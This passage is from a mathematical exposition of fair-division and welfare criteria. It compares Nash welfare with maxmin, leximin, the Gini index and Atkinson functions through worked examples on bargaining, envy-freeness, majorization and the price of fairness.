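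Rawls's own principle is less exposed to the objection because it concerns classes rather than individuals, so one person's gain of a single unit could not determine the choice. But this reply does not help anyone who uses maxmin to divide bandwidth or medical treatment among particular people.

A finite e avoids the extreme verdicts while still favouring the poor. In the example, the Atkinson function ranks (10, 100, 1000, 1000) higher until e reaches about 8.3, far above nearly all the estimates. Values above 1 still limit how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. At e = 2, if one person falls from 2 to 1, the sum falls by 0.5, and no gain to one other person who has 2 can add that much. Gains to two such people could, if each rose from 2 to 10, but under maxmin the change would be worse however many people gained.

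## What does the Nash welfare criterion add?

Nash welfare, written as the geometric mean, is the equally distributed equivalent in Atkinson's family at e = 1. It therefore equals the mean times one minus the Atkinson index:

NW = μ(1 − A)

For (3, 4, 6, 8, 9) this is 6 × 0.922 = 5.53. A related index gives the same result. The mean log deviation, L, is the logarithm of the mean divided by the geometric mean, so

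NW = μ × exp(−L).

In the example L is 0.081, and exp(−0.081) is again 0.922. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* treats both indices as measures of how far the geometric mean falls below the arithmetic mean. Both are zero at equal shares, fall after every progressive transfer and stay the same if everyone's amount doubles.

With a fixed total, Nash welfare ranks allocations the same way as the mean log deviation. When totals differ, a larger total can make up for greater inequality. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 10) raises the Atkinson index from 0 to 0.25, but the geometric mean rises from 1 to 4.47. As long as everyone has a positive amount, any gain to anyone raises the product, so levelling down never increases Nash welfare.

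Nash welfare and the Gini index can still disagree when the total is fixed, because a transfer's effect on the sum of logarithms depends on how much the two people have, while its effect on the Gini index depends on their ranks.

| Allocation | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Gini index | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10, 10) | 100 | 4.64 | 1 | 0.286 | 18 |
| (2, 7, 12) | 168 | 5.52 | 2 | 0.317 | 16.67 |

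Going from the upper row to the lower one doubles the poorest person's amount, reduces the middle person's by 30% and increases the richest person's by 20%. Since 2 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.68, the product of the three amounts rises by 68%. The Gini index also rises, because the middle person gives 2 units to the richest and only 1 to the poorest. Nash welfare can also disagree with maxmin. For example, it ranks (1, 11, 12) above (2, 2, 20).

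### Changing one person's units

Suppose two people can have either (1, 4) or (2, 3), where the first number is always the same person's amount. Now suppose we measure that person's amounts in units a tenth of the size, which multiplies them by 10.

| Criterion | (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (10, 4) | (20, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | **2** | **4** | 3 |
| Gini index | 0.3 | **0.1** | **0.214** | 0.370 |
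| Variance | 2.25 | **0.25** | **9** | 72.25 |
| Product | 4 | **6** | 40 | **60** |

The better score in each pair is in bold. The ranking reverses under maxmin, the Gini index and the variance, but not under the product. Changing one person's units multiplies every allocation's product by the same number, so it cannot change the ranking.

No other criterion that treats people symmetrically and counts every gain as an improvement has this property for positive amounts. Suppose such a criterion ranked (1, 6) above (2, 3). Multiplying the first person's amounts by 3 and dividing the second person's by 3 must preserve the ranking, so the criterion would rank (3, 2) above (6, 1). By symmetry, it would then rank (2, 3) above (1, 6), a contradiction. The same argument rules out ranking (2, 3) above (1, 6), so the two must tie.

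The argument works for any two allocations with equal products. In larger groups, it works for two people at a time while the others' amounts stay fixed. Every allocation therefore ties with the one that gives everybody the geometric mean of the original amounts, and the larger of two equal splits is better.

Moulin pairs each of the three main welfare criteria with one such independence property. Only Nash welfare is independent of the unit used for each person. Only the simple total is independent of each person's zero, since adding 10 to one person's amount in every allocation adds 10 to every total. Only leximin both satisfies the transfer principle and keeps the same ranking when everyone's amount is rescaled in the same way, such as by squaring. The table also lists the changes of scale that never alter a ranking for the other criteria.

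| Criterion | Harmless changes of scale | What an analyst must be able to compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, leximin, any single quantile | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Who has more |
| Total | One multiplier for everyone, plus a separate constant for each person | One person's gain with another's loss |
| Variance, interquartile range, Sen's μ(1 − G) | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Who has more, and by how much |
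| Gini index, P90/P10 ratio, Atkinson functions with e other than 0 or 1 | One multiplier for everyone | Who has more, and how many times as much |
| Nash welfare | A separate multiplier for each person | Nothing, provided that each person's scale has a meaningful zero |

The condition in the last row is essential. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, review the case where both the unit and the zero of each person's scale are arbitrary. The only continuous rankings that place an outcome higher when everyone gains are then dictatorships, which depend only on one person's amounts. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. It doesn't apply to Nash welfare, which uses a non-arbitrary zero for each person, so that it makes sense to say someone's amount has doubled.

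### When independence of units is useful

Amounts of money or bandwidth are already in the same units for everyone, so nobody has a reason to rescale one person's. The property matters when the numbers describe tastes, which have no common scale. Moulin's example is a radio in a shared room, where each person likes one station and the manager divides the playing time. Suppose six people like jazz, three like rock and one likes folk.

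Maximizing Nash welfare gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans. If a station with n fans plays for a fraction x of the time, each fan's utility is proportional to x, so extra time raises the sum of log utilities at a rate of n/x. At the best division, this rate must be the same for every station. Multiplying a fan's utility by a positive number only adds a constant to the sum, so it doesn't change the best division.

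| Criterion | All enjoy their station equally | Rock fans claim to enjoy theirs three times as much | The folk fan claims to enjoy it half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Jazz 100% | Rock 100% | Jazz 100% |
| Maxmin | 33% each | Jazz 43%, rock 14%, folk 43% | Jazz 25%, rock 25%, folk 50% |
| Nash welfare | Jazz 60%, rock 30%, folk 10% | Jazz 60%, rock 30%, folk 10% | Jazz 60%, rock 30%, folk 10% |

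People can thus gain by exaggerating their enjoyment if the manager maximises the total, or by understating it if the manager maximises the minimum, but neither lie has any effect under Nash welfare.

Nash welfare also gives more to people who are easy to please. In another of Moulin's examples, there are five stations. Two people each like only one, a different one for each, and the other three people each like two of the remaining three. Under leximin, everyone hears a station they like 28.6% of the time. Maximising the total means never playing the two unpopular stations. Under Nash welfare, each station plays a fifth of the time, so the two inflexible people hear a station they like 20% of the time and the three flexible people 40%. Moulin finds leximin too generous to the inflexible listeners and maximising the total too harsh on them.

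Moulin's preference for the compromise depends on what the numbers mean. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, Nash welfare would pick the boat by a lottery weighted by the number of passengers, but Moulin expects that nobody would hesitate to save the fullest boat. If radio stations share airtime and each carries the only news from some listeners' home town, he thinks equal time makes a lot of sense. Nash welfare's independence of units is useful when the analyst does not trust the units, but it discards information when they are reliable.

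### Nash's bargaining problem

The criterion comes from a theory about bargaining, and John Nash did not present it as a measure of welfare. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in several ways, each with a utility for every possible agreement. He set both utilities to zero at the outcome in which they do not cooperate, which leaves only the units arbitrary. The set of available utility pairs is closed, bounded and convex, since the two can always agree on a lottery between two deals. He then made three assumptions about the agreement they reach:

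- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If some of the agreements they did not choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same.
- If the set of available utility pairs is symmetric, both get the same utility.

These assumptions leave only the agreement with the largest product of utilities. For example, the first person could get a utility of up to 8, the second could get up to 2, or they could agree on any mixture in between. The product is largest at (4, 1). If we measure the first person's utility in units of 4, this point becomes (1, 1), and the available pairs are those that add up to no more than 2. This set is symmetric, so by the symmetry assumption the agreement must be (1, 1), which is (4, 1) in the original units.

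For any other convex set, Nash rescaled the point with the largest product to (1, 1) in the same way. No available pair can then add up to more than 2, because some mixture of such a pair with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a symmetric set whose solution is (1, 1), and removing the unavailable pairs from that larger set does not change the solution.

Nash illustrated the result with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap nine possessions. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill also gave up a box, the gains would be 8 and 6. Maxmin would favour adding the box, but the product of the gains would fall from 60 to 48. If Jack's utilities were measured in units half as large, the gains would be 12 and 10 without the box and 8 and 12 with it, and maxmin would favour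 leaving it out.

Such an agreement is not necessarily fair. Nash's symmetry assumption represents equal bargaining skill, but someone with little to lose if talks break down still gets a better deal than someone who would be ruined. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) turned the product into a criterion for a whole society. They replaced the breakdown of talks with an "origin", a state that is among the worst for every individual. They required the social ranking to satisfy the Pareto principle, treat individuals symmetrically, be continuous, and depend only on individuals' preferences about the options being compared and the origin. Under these conditions, society ranks options by the product of individuals' gains over the origin.

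### Proportional fairness

Network engineers call the same solution proportional fairness, after a property it has whenever the feasible set is convex. For the allocation x with the largest product and any other feasible allocation y,

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ) / xᵢ ≤ 0.

If a group switches away from the allocation that maximizes Nash welfare, its members' percentage gains never add up to more than their percentage losses. When the office radio switches from 60% jazz, 30% rock and 10% folk to equal thirds, the folk fan gains 233% and the three rock fans gain 11% each, 267% in total. The six jazz fans lose 44% each, which is also 267% in total.

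The property holds because x maximises the sum of logarithms. If the percentage gains from moving to y outweighed the losses, a small step from x towards y would raise that sum, and convexity makes such a step possible. Conversely, if the percentage changes add up to zero or less, the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ average at most 1. Their geometric mean is at most their ordinary mean, so the product is no larger in y than in x.

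Without convexity the property can fail. If the only options are (4, 4) and (1, 15), the first has the larger product, 16 against 15, but in a switch to the second, one person loses 75% and the other gains 275%.

### Equal budgets

When the goods are divisible, maximising Nash welfare also gives the outcome of an imaginary market. Everyone receives the same budget, say $1 of play money, each good has a price, and people buy whatever they like best within their budget. If everything is sold at these prices and everyone spends the whole budget, the result is a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have afforded every other person's purchases. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, credit the idea to the economist Hal Varian. They note that when a person's value for a bundle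 is the sum of the values of its parts, the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximise Nash welfare.

Anna and Ben are to share a piece of land and a boat, both divisible (the boat by the week). Anna values the land at 80 and the boat at 20, and Ben values them at 60 and 40. The product of the values they receive is largest when Anna gets five sixths of the land and Ben gets the boat and the rest of the land. Anna's share is then worth 66.7 to her, and Ben's is worth 50 to him.

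The matching prices are $1.20 for the land and $0.80 for the boat. Anna spends her dollar on five sixths of the land because the land gives her 66.7 units of value per dollar and the boat only 25. Ben gets 50 per dollar from either good, and he spends $0.80 on the boat and $0.20 on the land.

Such prices always exist when the product of utilities is largest. Giving a person a small slice of a good raises the sum of logarithms by their value for the slice divided by their total utility, so each good must go to people for whom this ratio is highest. If we set the good's price equal to that highest ratio, each person's purchases cost their total utility divided by itself, which is 1. Nobody can buy a better bundle with the same budget, because no other good gives them more value for its price than the goods they already have.

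Maxmin does not prevent envy in this way. If Ben's values are rescaled to 30 for the land and 20 for the boat, which doesn't change his tastes, maxmin gives him the boat and six elevenths of the land, so that he and Anna each have 36.4. Anna values Ben's share at 63.6, so she envies him.

### Goods that cannot be split

When a family divides furniture or jewellery, envy may be unavoidable, for example if two people want the same ring. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, allows someone to prefer another person's bundle as long as removing some single item from it would end the envy.

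This standard is easy to meet on its own. If people take turns picking their favourite remaining item, as in a sports draft, any envy a later picker feels towards an earlier one would disappear if the earlier picker's first item were removed. But a draft may leave swaps that both sides would welcome. Caragiannis and colleagues found that several natural attempts to combine the standard with Pareto efficiency fail, including maximising total utility and maximising the minimum utility. Computing the market outcome as if the goods were divisible and then rounding it can also fail.

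If each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items, every allocation that maximises the product of people's values is both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. It is Pareto efficient because a Pareto improvement would raise the product. To show that it is envy-free up to one good, suppose instead that Anna would still prefer Ben's bundle to hers whichever single item were removed from his. Let a be Anna's value for her own bundle, a′ her value for Ben's, and b Ben's value for his own.

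1. Of the items in Ben's bundle that Anna values, choose the one for which Ben's value is smallest relative to Anna's. Call these values t for Ben and s for Anna.
2. The smallest ratio cannot exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, so t/s ≤ b/a′.
3. Anna prefers Ben's bundle even without this item, so a + s < a′.
4. Multiplying the two gives t(a + s) < sb, which rearranges to (a + s)(b − t) > ab.

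Moving the item to Anna would therefore raise the product, so the original allocation did not have the largest one.

Suppose there are four identical chairs, which Anna values at 1 each and Ben at 10 each. Maxmin gives Anna three chairs and Ben one, for utilities of 3 and 10. Ben would envy Anna even if one of her chairs were removed, because he values the remaining two at 20 and his own at 10. Maximising the total utility gives all four chairs to Ben. The product of their utilities is largest when each has two. Envy depends only on how one person values different bundles, not on the units in which Anna and Ben express their values, so a criterion that responds to those units can easily fail to limit envy. According to *Compatibility of Fairness and Nash Welfare under Subadditive Valuations* (Barman and Suzuki, 2024), Warut Suksompong has proved that no rule based only on people's utilities,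 other than maximising their product, always achieves envy-freeness up to one good.

The result has been used in practice on Spliddit, a free website where people divide 1,000 points among the goods they want to share. The site's earlier method puzzled a user who was dividing furniture among four brothers. In a trial with five items and three people who valued all the items equally, it gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. The method maximised total value among allocations that met a minimum standard, and every division that gave everyone at least one item met that standard and had the same total. The product of the numbers of items people receive is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for the division the method chose and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for the more natural 2-2-1 split. Spliddit switched to Nash welfare in May 2016.

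### Constraints and restricted values

The theorem assumes that anyone may receive any bundle, but timetables restrict which courses a student can take together, and public housing has quotas. In *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah study a broad class of constraints called matroids, which includes caps on how many items of each category a person may receive. They prove that a permitted allocation with the largest product is still efficient among the permitted allocations, but the guarantee against envy is half as strong. If someone's own bundle is worth 5 to them, another person's bundle, with one good removed, is worth at most 10 to them. The proof values each bundle by its best permitted part, which turns the problem into an unconstrained one in which extra items add less and less value. Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved a weaker form of their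 theorem for values of that kind.

The best permitted allocation may leave some goods unassigned, which is a problem if the goods are hospital shifts that someone has to work. For a large subclass of constraints that includes caps by category, Cookson and colleagues prove that the same guarantee holds for the allocation with the largest product among those that assign every good.

Researchers have also studied when allocations that maximize Nash welfare meet standards stricter than envy-freeness up to one good. One standard requires envy to disappear after the removal of any good, including the least valuable. Another requires each person to get at least their maximin share, which is the highest value, by their own valuation, that they can give the worst bundle when they divide the goods into as many bundles as there are people. One version applies this test to the pooled goods of any two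 people, and a stricter version applies it to the pooled goods of every group. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025), in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair*, calculate what fraction of each standard these allocations are guaranteed to meet when people's values for the goods can take only a few levels.

| Criterion and possible values | Envy up to any good | Share within any pair | Share within any group of up to n people |
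|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, the same two values for everyone | 1 | 6/7 | 2/3 |
| Nash, two values that may differ between people | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Nash, three or more values | 0 | 0.618 | 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) |
| Leximin, the same two values for everyone, one k times the other | 1/k | 2/(k + 1) | 1/k |

Leximin's guarantees disappear as k grows. Suppose that Anna values each of 11 identical items at 1 and Ben values each at 10. Leximin gives Anna ten items and Ben one, so that both have 10, but Ben values Anna's bundle at 90 even after one item is removed. Nash welfare divides the items six to five. The two criteria coincide when people only say yes or no to each good, but they can differ as soon as other answers are allowed. Lin and colleagues also show that no other power function in the Atkinson family guarantees a fixed fraction of any of these standards, even with two values. The abrupt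 drop with a third value is a reason not to expect much more than envy-freeness up to one good in ordinary cases.

### Finding the largest product

With indivisible goods, the division with the largest product can be very hard to find. If two people value every item identically, the product is largest when the two bundles are as equal as possible. Finding that division would also settle whether the item values can be split into two groups with equal sums, a standard NP-hard problem for which no efficient general method is known. Maxmin and the Gini index share this difficulty, since they select the same division in this case.

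In *Easier, but Not Easy*, Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026) study the case where each good is worth more to a person than all lower-ranked goods together, so a person compares two bundles by the best item on which they differ. Maximizing Nash welfare is still NP-hard in this case for an arbitrary number of people, even if everyone ranks the goods in the same order. For a fixed number of people who agree on the order, they give an efficient exact method. The best known efficient method for additive values guarantees about 69% of the largest geometric mean, and they raise this to about 71% for their special case.

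Approximate solutions are a poor substitute here because, as Caragiannis and colleagues point out, an allocation that achieves a fixed fraction of the largest product need not satisfy any of their fairness guarantees. Their exact method relies on Spliddit's values being whole numbers of points, and it solved problems with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. The worst-case results are therefore of little practical concern for households dividing an inheritance.

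### When someone has nothing

A single zero makes the product zero, so Nash welfare ties (0, 1, 1) with (0, 100, 100) and ranks both below (0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Zeros can easily arise when goods are indivisible and there are fewer items than people.

Caragiannis and colleagues handle the case where every possible product is zero in two steps. They first find the largest number of people who can all get something of value, then maximise the product among those people. Their theorem still holds under this rule. But the rule puts the number of people with more than zero first, however little they have, so it also ranks (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) above (0, 100, 100).

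Once zeros are allowed, no continuous ranking can be independent of each person's units and also count every Pareto improvement as better. Weymark and Tsui (1997) prove this in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*. For example, a symmetric criterion that is independent of each person's units must tie (ε, 2) with (2ε, 1) for any positive ε, because their products are equal. As ε shrinks, the two approach (0, 2) and (0, 1). A continuous criterion must tie these as well, although one person has twice as much in the first and nobody has less. If all amounts are positive, the rankings that meet these conditions rank by a product in which each person's amount may have its own exponent, and symmetry makes the exponents equal.

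### Where is zero?

Adding a constant to one person's amounts can reverse a Nash ranking. The product is higher for (2, 3) than for (1, 4), but if the first person also has 10 units from elsewhere, it is higher for (11, 4) than for (12, 3), by 44 to 36. Adding or subtracting the same amount for everyone can also reverse the ranking. The product is higher for (3, 10) than for (4, 7), by 30 to 28, but if each person needs 2 units to survive and the analyst counts only what is left over, the products are 8 and 10.

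Moulin shows how awkward this can be when the problem has no obvious zero. Suppose a town on a line from 0 to 1 has to place a swimming pool, and two people live at 0 and 1/2. If each person's utility is 1 minus their distance to the pool, the product of utilities is largest with the pool at 1/4, halfway between them. Another way is to set each person's utility to zero at the location that is worst for them, which is only 1/2 away for the person at 1/2. The product is then largest with the pool at 1/2, where that person lives.

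Maxmin also moves from 1/4 to 1/2 in this example. The total does not, because it ranks all the locations between the two homes equally under both definitions. Nash welfare's dependence on the zero is therefore a weakness compared with the total, but hardly one compared with maxmin or the Gini index, which need the same zero and the same unit for everyone. Nash welfare is well justified where the problem supplies a zero, such as receiving none of the goods or walking away from a negotiation. For incomes, an analyst has to defend the choice between zero income and a subsistence level.

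### Low minimums

Nash welfare gives the worst-off person no guaranteed priority. It ranks (1, 101) above (10, 10) because the product of the amounts is 101 rather than 100, although one person loses 90% of what they had. The logarithm rises without limit, so a large enough gain to one person can make up for any loss that leaves the other with more than zero.

When n people divide goods, however, the criterion does guarantee each of them at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole collection, just as Anna and Ben each got at least 50 out of 100. In the market with equal budgets, each person spends one dollar and all the goods are sold, so the prices add up to n dollars. One dollar is therefore enough to buy a fraction 1/n of every good, and each person buys a bundle they value at least that much.

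Indivisible goods weaken this protection. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that maximizing Nash welfare gives each of n people at least a fraction 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of their maximin share, and that it guarantees no larger fraction. The fraction is one half for three people and about a tenth for a hundred. Suppose Carla values a painting at 10, two pianos at 19 each and two lamps at 4 each. Two other people each value one piano at 2, one lamp at 1 and everything else at 0, and they want different pianos and different lamps. The largest product, 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, leaves Carla with only the painting. Giving her a piano as well lowers the product to 29 × 1 × 3 = 87. But she could have split the goods into bundles worth 18, 19 and 19 to her, so her maximin share is 18.

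Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Maximizing Nash welfare gave everyone their full maximin share in over 95% of 1,281 real divisions recorded on Spliddit, and nobody in any of them got less than three quarters of their share. Most of the groups had about three people, so the figures are less informative about large groups.

A larger e in the Atkinson family protects the worst off more strongly, but the ranking then again depends on the units used for each person. At e = 2, a smaller sum of 1/x is better, so (2, 3), with a sum of 0.83, ranks above (1, 4), with a sum of 1.25. Multiplying the first person's amounts by 10 reverses the ranking, because (20, 3) has a sum of 0.38 and (10, 4) has a sum of 0.35.

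## In which allocation problems do all the criteria choose the same allocation?

Someone dividing a resource needs only the best feasible allocation, and the criteria can agree on that even if they rank the other allocations differently. Suppose three people share 12 units, and one of them can use at most 2, so an equal split is impossible. Leximin, the Gini index, the variance and Nash welfare all choose (2, 5, 5).

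| Allocation | Running totals | Minimum | Gini index | Variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 5) | 2, 7, 12 | 2 | 0.167 | 2 | 50 |
| (2, 4, 6) | 2, 6, 12 | 2 | 0.222 | 2.67 | 48 |
| (0, 6, 6) | 0, 6, 12 | 0 | 0.333 | 8 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 10) | 1, 2, 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 10 |

No feasible allocation has a higher running total than (2, 5, 5) at any position, counting from the poorest. If the restricted person gets a, the poorest person has at most a, which is at most 2. The two poorest together have at most a + (12 − a)/2 = 6 + a/2, which is at most 7. Every feasible allocation therefore majorizes (2, 5, 5). *A Characterization of Simultaneous Optimization, Majorization, and (Bi-)Submodular Polyhedra* (Schoot Uiterkamp, 2024) calls such an allocation a least-majorized element. By the Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya theorem, (2, 5, 5) has the lowest value of every Schur-convex index and the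 highest sum of any concave function of the individual amounts.

Quantile ranges are not Schur-convex, so minimising one can lead to an allocation other than the least-majorized one. Suppose five people share 22 units and two of them can use at most 2 each. The least-majorized allocation is (2, 2, 6, 6, 6), with an interquartile range of 4. The interquartile range is zero for (2, 2, 2, 2, 14), so minimising it would give one person nearly two thirds of the total.

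### Limits on groups

Limits can apply to groups as well as to individuals. Suppose four villages draw water from two wells. Villages A and B can reach only the north well, which yields 6 units a day. Village D can reach only the south well, which yields 10, and C can reach both. Each group of villages can draw no more than the combined yield of the wells its members can reach. For example, A and B together can draw at most 6 units a day, and A and C together can draw at most 16.

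These limits have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a person never raises the limit of a larger group by more than that of a smaller group inside it. Adding C to a group that contains only A raises the limit from 6 to 16, but adding C to a group that contains A and D does not raise it, because A and D can already reach both wells. Mathematicians call the feasible set a base polyhedron if the total is fixed, every group has a limit, and the limits have diminishing returns.

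The procedure for finding the least-majorized allocation starts with the group that has the lowest limit per member and divides that limit equally among its members. It then repeats this step for the others with what is left. Here A and B come first and get 3 units each. C and D then get 5 each from the remaining 10, so the allocation is (3, 3, 5, 5).

Its running totals are 3, 6, 11 and 16. In any other division of the 16 units, A and B together have an amount s of at most 6. The poorest village therefore has at most 3, and the two poorest have at most 6. The poorer of C and D has at most half of 16 − s, so the three poorest villages have at most 8 + s/2, which is at most 11. The same argument works for any number of villages and wells. Diminishing returns are needed to ensure that the allocation found this way does not break any other group's limit.

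### Groups that can leave

Limits of this kind also arise when people are free to leave. Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, imagine a society whose members believe in equality but act selfishly. A group will leave if it can earn more on its own than the society gives it. The core is the set of allocations under which no group would leave. Since the total is fixed, giving one group enough to stay limits what everyone else can have.

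One application is a firm run by its workers. Suppose four workers can produce 12, 9, 6 and 5 units, and any group that sets up a firm pays a fixed cost of 4. Together they have 28 units to share. An equal split of 7 each would fail, because the two most productive workers would get 14 between them but could earn 17 by leaving to set up their own firm.

Dutta and Ray's procedure starts with the group that could earn the most per member and pays each member that average. Here that group is the two most productive workers, who get 8.5 each. The procedure then repeats this step for the other workers, counting what they add to the earnings of those already paid. The result is (8.5, 8.5, 6, 5), so the two most productive workers pay the whole fixed cost. The Shapley value, a standard way of sharing the gains from cooperation, instead charges each worker 1 unit and gives (11, 8, 5, 4).

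A game is convex if a person always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. Dutta and Ray prove that in a convex game, every other allocation in the core majorizes the one their procedure finds. Convexity is the counterpart of diminishing returns in the limits.

Without the condition, the agreement can break down. In another of their examples, four people share 10 units, and what each group could earn on its own leaves only the allocations

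(1 + s, 2 − s, 3 − s, 4 + s), with s between 0 and ½.

The condition fails because the third person adds 3 units to what the fourth earns alone, but only 2.5 to what the second and fourth earn together. The criteria then choose different allocations.

| Criterion | Choice |
|---|---|
| Leximin | (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5) |
| Nash welfare | (1.34, 1.66, 2.66, 4.34) |
| Variance | (1, 2, 3, 4) |
| Gini index | All of these tie |

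The total is fixed, and the set is convex, so neither property is enough to guarantee agreement.

### Transfers between two people

In this example, the allocation can change only if all four people's amounts change together. The poorest and the richest gain while the other two lose, and the criteria weigh these gains and losses differently. In a base polyhedron, any allocation that is not the best can be improved by a progressive transfer between just two people. Such a transfer is an improvement under leximin, the Gini index, the variance and Nash welfare, so none of them can choose an allocation where one is still possible.

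A least-majorized element can also exist without this structure. If all the allocations in a set have the same total and the equal split is one of them, then the equal split is least-majorized. For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla share 12 units and a rule requires Anna and Ben to receive the same amount, all the criteria choose (4, 4, 4).

If Ben and Carla already have 3 units each from elsewhere, giving Anna and Ben *a* units each leaves Anna with *a*, Ben with *a* + 3 and Carla with 15 − 2*a*. Leximin now selects (5, 8, 5), minimizing the variance gives (4.5, 7.5, 6), and maximizing Nash welfare gives about (4.6, 7.6, 5.8). The Gini index is the same for all three allocations. Raising *a* gives more to Anna and Ben and less to Carla, so no transfer can involve only two people.

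Schoot Uiterkamp therefore asked which feasible sets would still have a single best allocation if people differed in what they already had and in how many others they shared with. Suppose household i has aᵢ members, already has bᵢ and receives xᵢ. The cost of an allocation is

Σ aᵢ φ((xᵢ + bᵢ)/aᵢ),

where φ is any convex function of the amount per member. If φ is the square, for example, the cost measures the variance among all the members of all the households. Schoot Uiterkamp proves that base polyhedra are the only closed, bounded and convex sets in which, for any household sizes and any existing amounts, one allocation minimises this cost for every φ.

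The work grew out of problems in power management. The operator of a battery on a local electricity grid might want to keep peak consumption low and the overall load as flat as possible. Here the existing amounts are the consumption that the operator cannot control. If the feasible schedules do not form a base polyhedron, then for some pattern of uncontrollable consumption, no schedule is best for every such goal. This is a strong reason to expect trade-offs in general, but the goals may still agree in a particular case, since the theorem concerns all possible existing amounts at once.

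When the units are indivisible, several allocations can tie for best. If three people share 13 whole units and one of them can use at most 2, the other two get 5 and 6 in either order. In *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I*, Frank and Murota (2019) prove that, among the whole-number allocations in a base polyhedron, the same ones are best whether we make the largest amounts as small as possible, make the smallest amounts as large as possible, or minimise the sum of squares. They note that this can fail when an allocation must belong to two base polyhedra at once.

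### Items that people either want or do not want

The criteria also agree in a common problem with indivisible goods, where each person either wants an item or does not, and values a bundle by the number of wanted items in it. The criteria then choose among allocations that give every wanted item to someone who wants it. Without this restriction, minimising the Gini index could mean giving nobody anything.

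The argument of Zhu and colleagues rests on what they call a narrowing transfer. It moves one item's worth of value from one person to another who has at least two items fewer, possibly through other people. Suppose seven books go to three people:

- Anna wants books 1 to 4 and has all of them.
- Ben wants books 4 to 6 and has books 5 and 6.
- Carla wants books 6 and 7 and has book 7.

Carla wants none of Anna's books. But Anna can give book 4 to Ben, who can then give book 6 to Carla. Anna's count falls from 4 to 3, Carla's rises from 1 to 2, and Ben still has 2.

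If a narrowing transfer is possible, the allocation cannot be best under any symmetric criterion that satisfies the strict transfer principle. It remains to show that all the allocations without one are equally good:

1. Compare an allocation with no narrowing transfer to the one that leximin ranks highest. The items whose owners differ between them form loops, which change nobody's count, and chains, each of which takes one item from the person at its start and adds one to the person at its end.
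2. Join up the chains so that nobody is at the start of one and the end of another. Then carry them out one at a time.
3. If leximin ranks the final allocation higher, at least one chain must have been an improvement. The person at its start had at least two more items than the person at its end at that moment.
4. The gap between them was at least as large at the beginning, because no chain adds to the count of someone who starts a chain or takes from someone who ends one. So a narrowing transfer was available from the outset, contrary to the assumption.

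All allocations without a narrowing transfer therefore have the same sorted list of counts as the leximin choice, so any symmetric criterion gives them the same score. The best allocations can still differ in who gets what, but Zhu and colleagues prove that each person's count differs by at most one between any two of them, and not at all if the items are divisible.

The result also holds for some cases in which a bundle is worth less than the sum of its parts. In *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add up*, Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) consider groups of households that apply for public housing. A group values a set of flats by how many of its households could each get a suitable flat from the set, so an extra flat adds either 1 or 0, and never adds more to a set than to a smaller set within it. They prove that every Pareto-efficient allocation has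 the largest total value, and that leximin and Nash welfare both choose the allocations with the smallest sum of squares among those with the largest total. These allocations are also envy-free up to one good.

The criteria can disagree when people want things to different degrees. For example, Ben valued the four chairs more than Anna did, and maxmin, Nash welfare and the largest total each divided them differently.

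Even with yes-or-no preferences, the criteria agree only about the best allocation and can rank the others differently. In this setting, the variance and the Gini index rank Zhu and colleagues' example allocations, (0, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 10), in opposite orders. If a practical obstacle rules out the best allocation, the choice among the remaining ones therefore depends on the criterion. Computer programs that use different criteria may also return different allocations if they stop before finding the best one.

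### Two links and three flows

All these cases have a fixed total, or restrict the choice to allocations with the largest total. Many problems do not have a fixed total. In Mo and Walrand's network, for example, one long data flow uses two links, and each link also carries one short flow. If both links have a capacity of 1 and the long flow gets t, each short flow can get 1 − t, so the total is 2 − t.

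| Criterion | Long flow | Each short flow | Total | Loss compared with the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 16.7% |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 25% |

The Gini index and the variance are also zero at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), though they are equally zero if nobody sends anything.

None of the three allocations is better than the others for every inequality-averse planner. The poorest flow does best under leximin, while the total is highest at (0, 1, 1). Giving the long flow one more unit takes a unit from each of the other two, so again no transfer can involve only two flows.

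### The price of fairness

The last column of the table shows what Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, call the price of fairness, the fraction of the largest possible total that a fair allocation gives up. They looked for the highest price that n people could ever have to pay, assuming that the feasible set is convex and that each person could get the same maximum if the others' amounts did not matter. For maxmin, the highest price is

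1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

For Nash welfare, the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

Larger versions of the two-link network show where these formulas come from. Suppose there are k links of capacity 1, each with one short flow, and n − k long flows that cross every link. The total is largest, at k, when the long flows get nothing.

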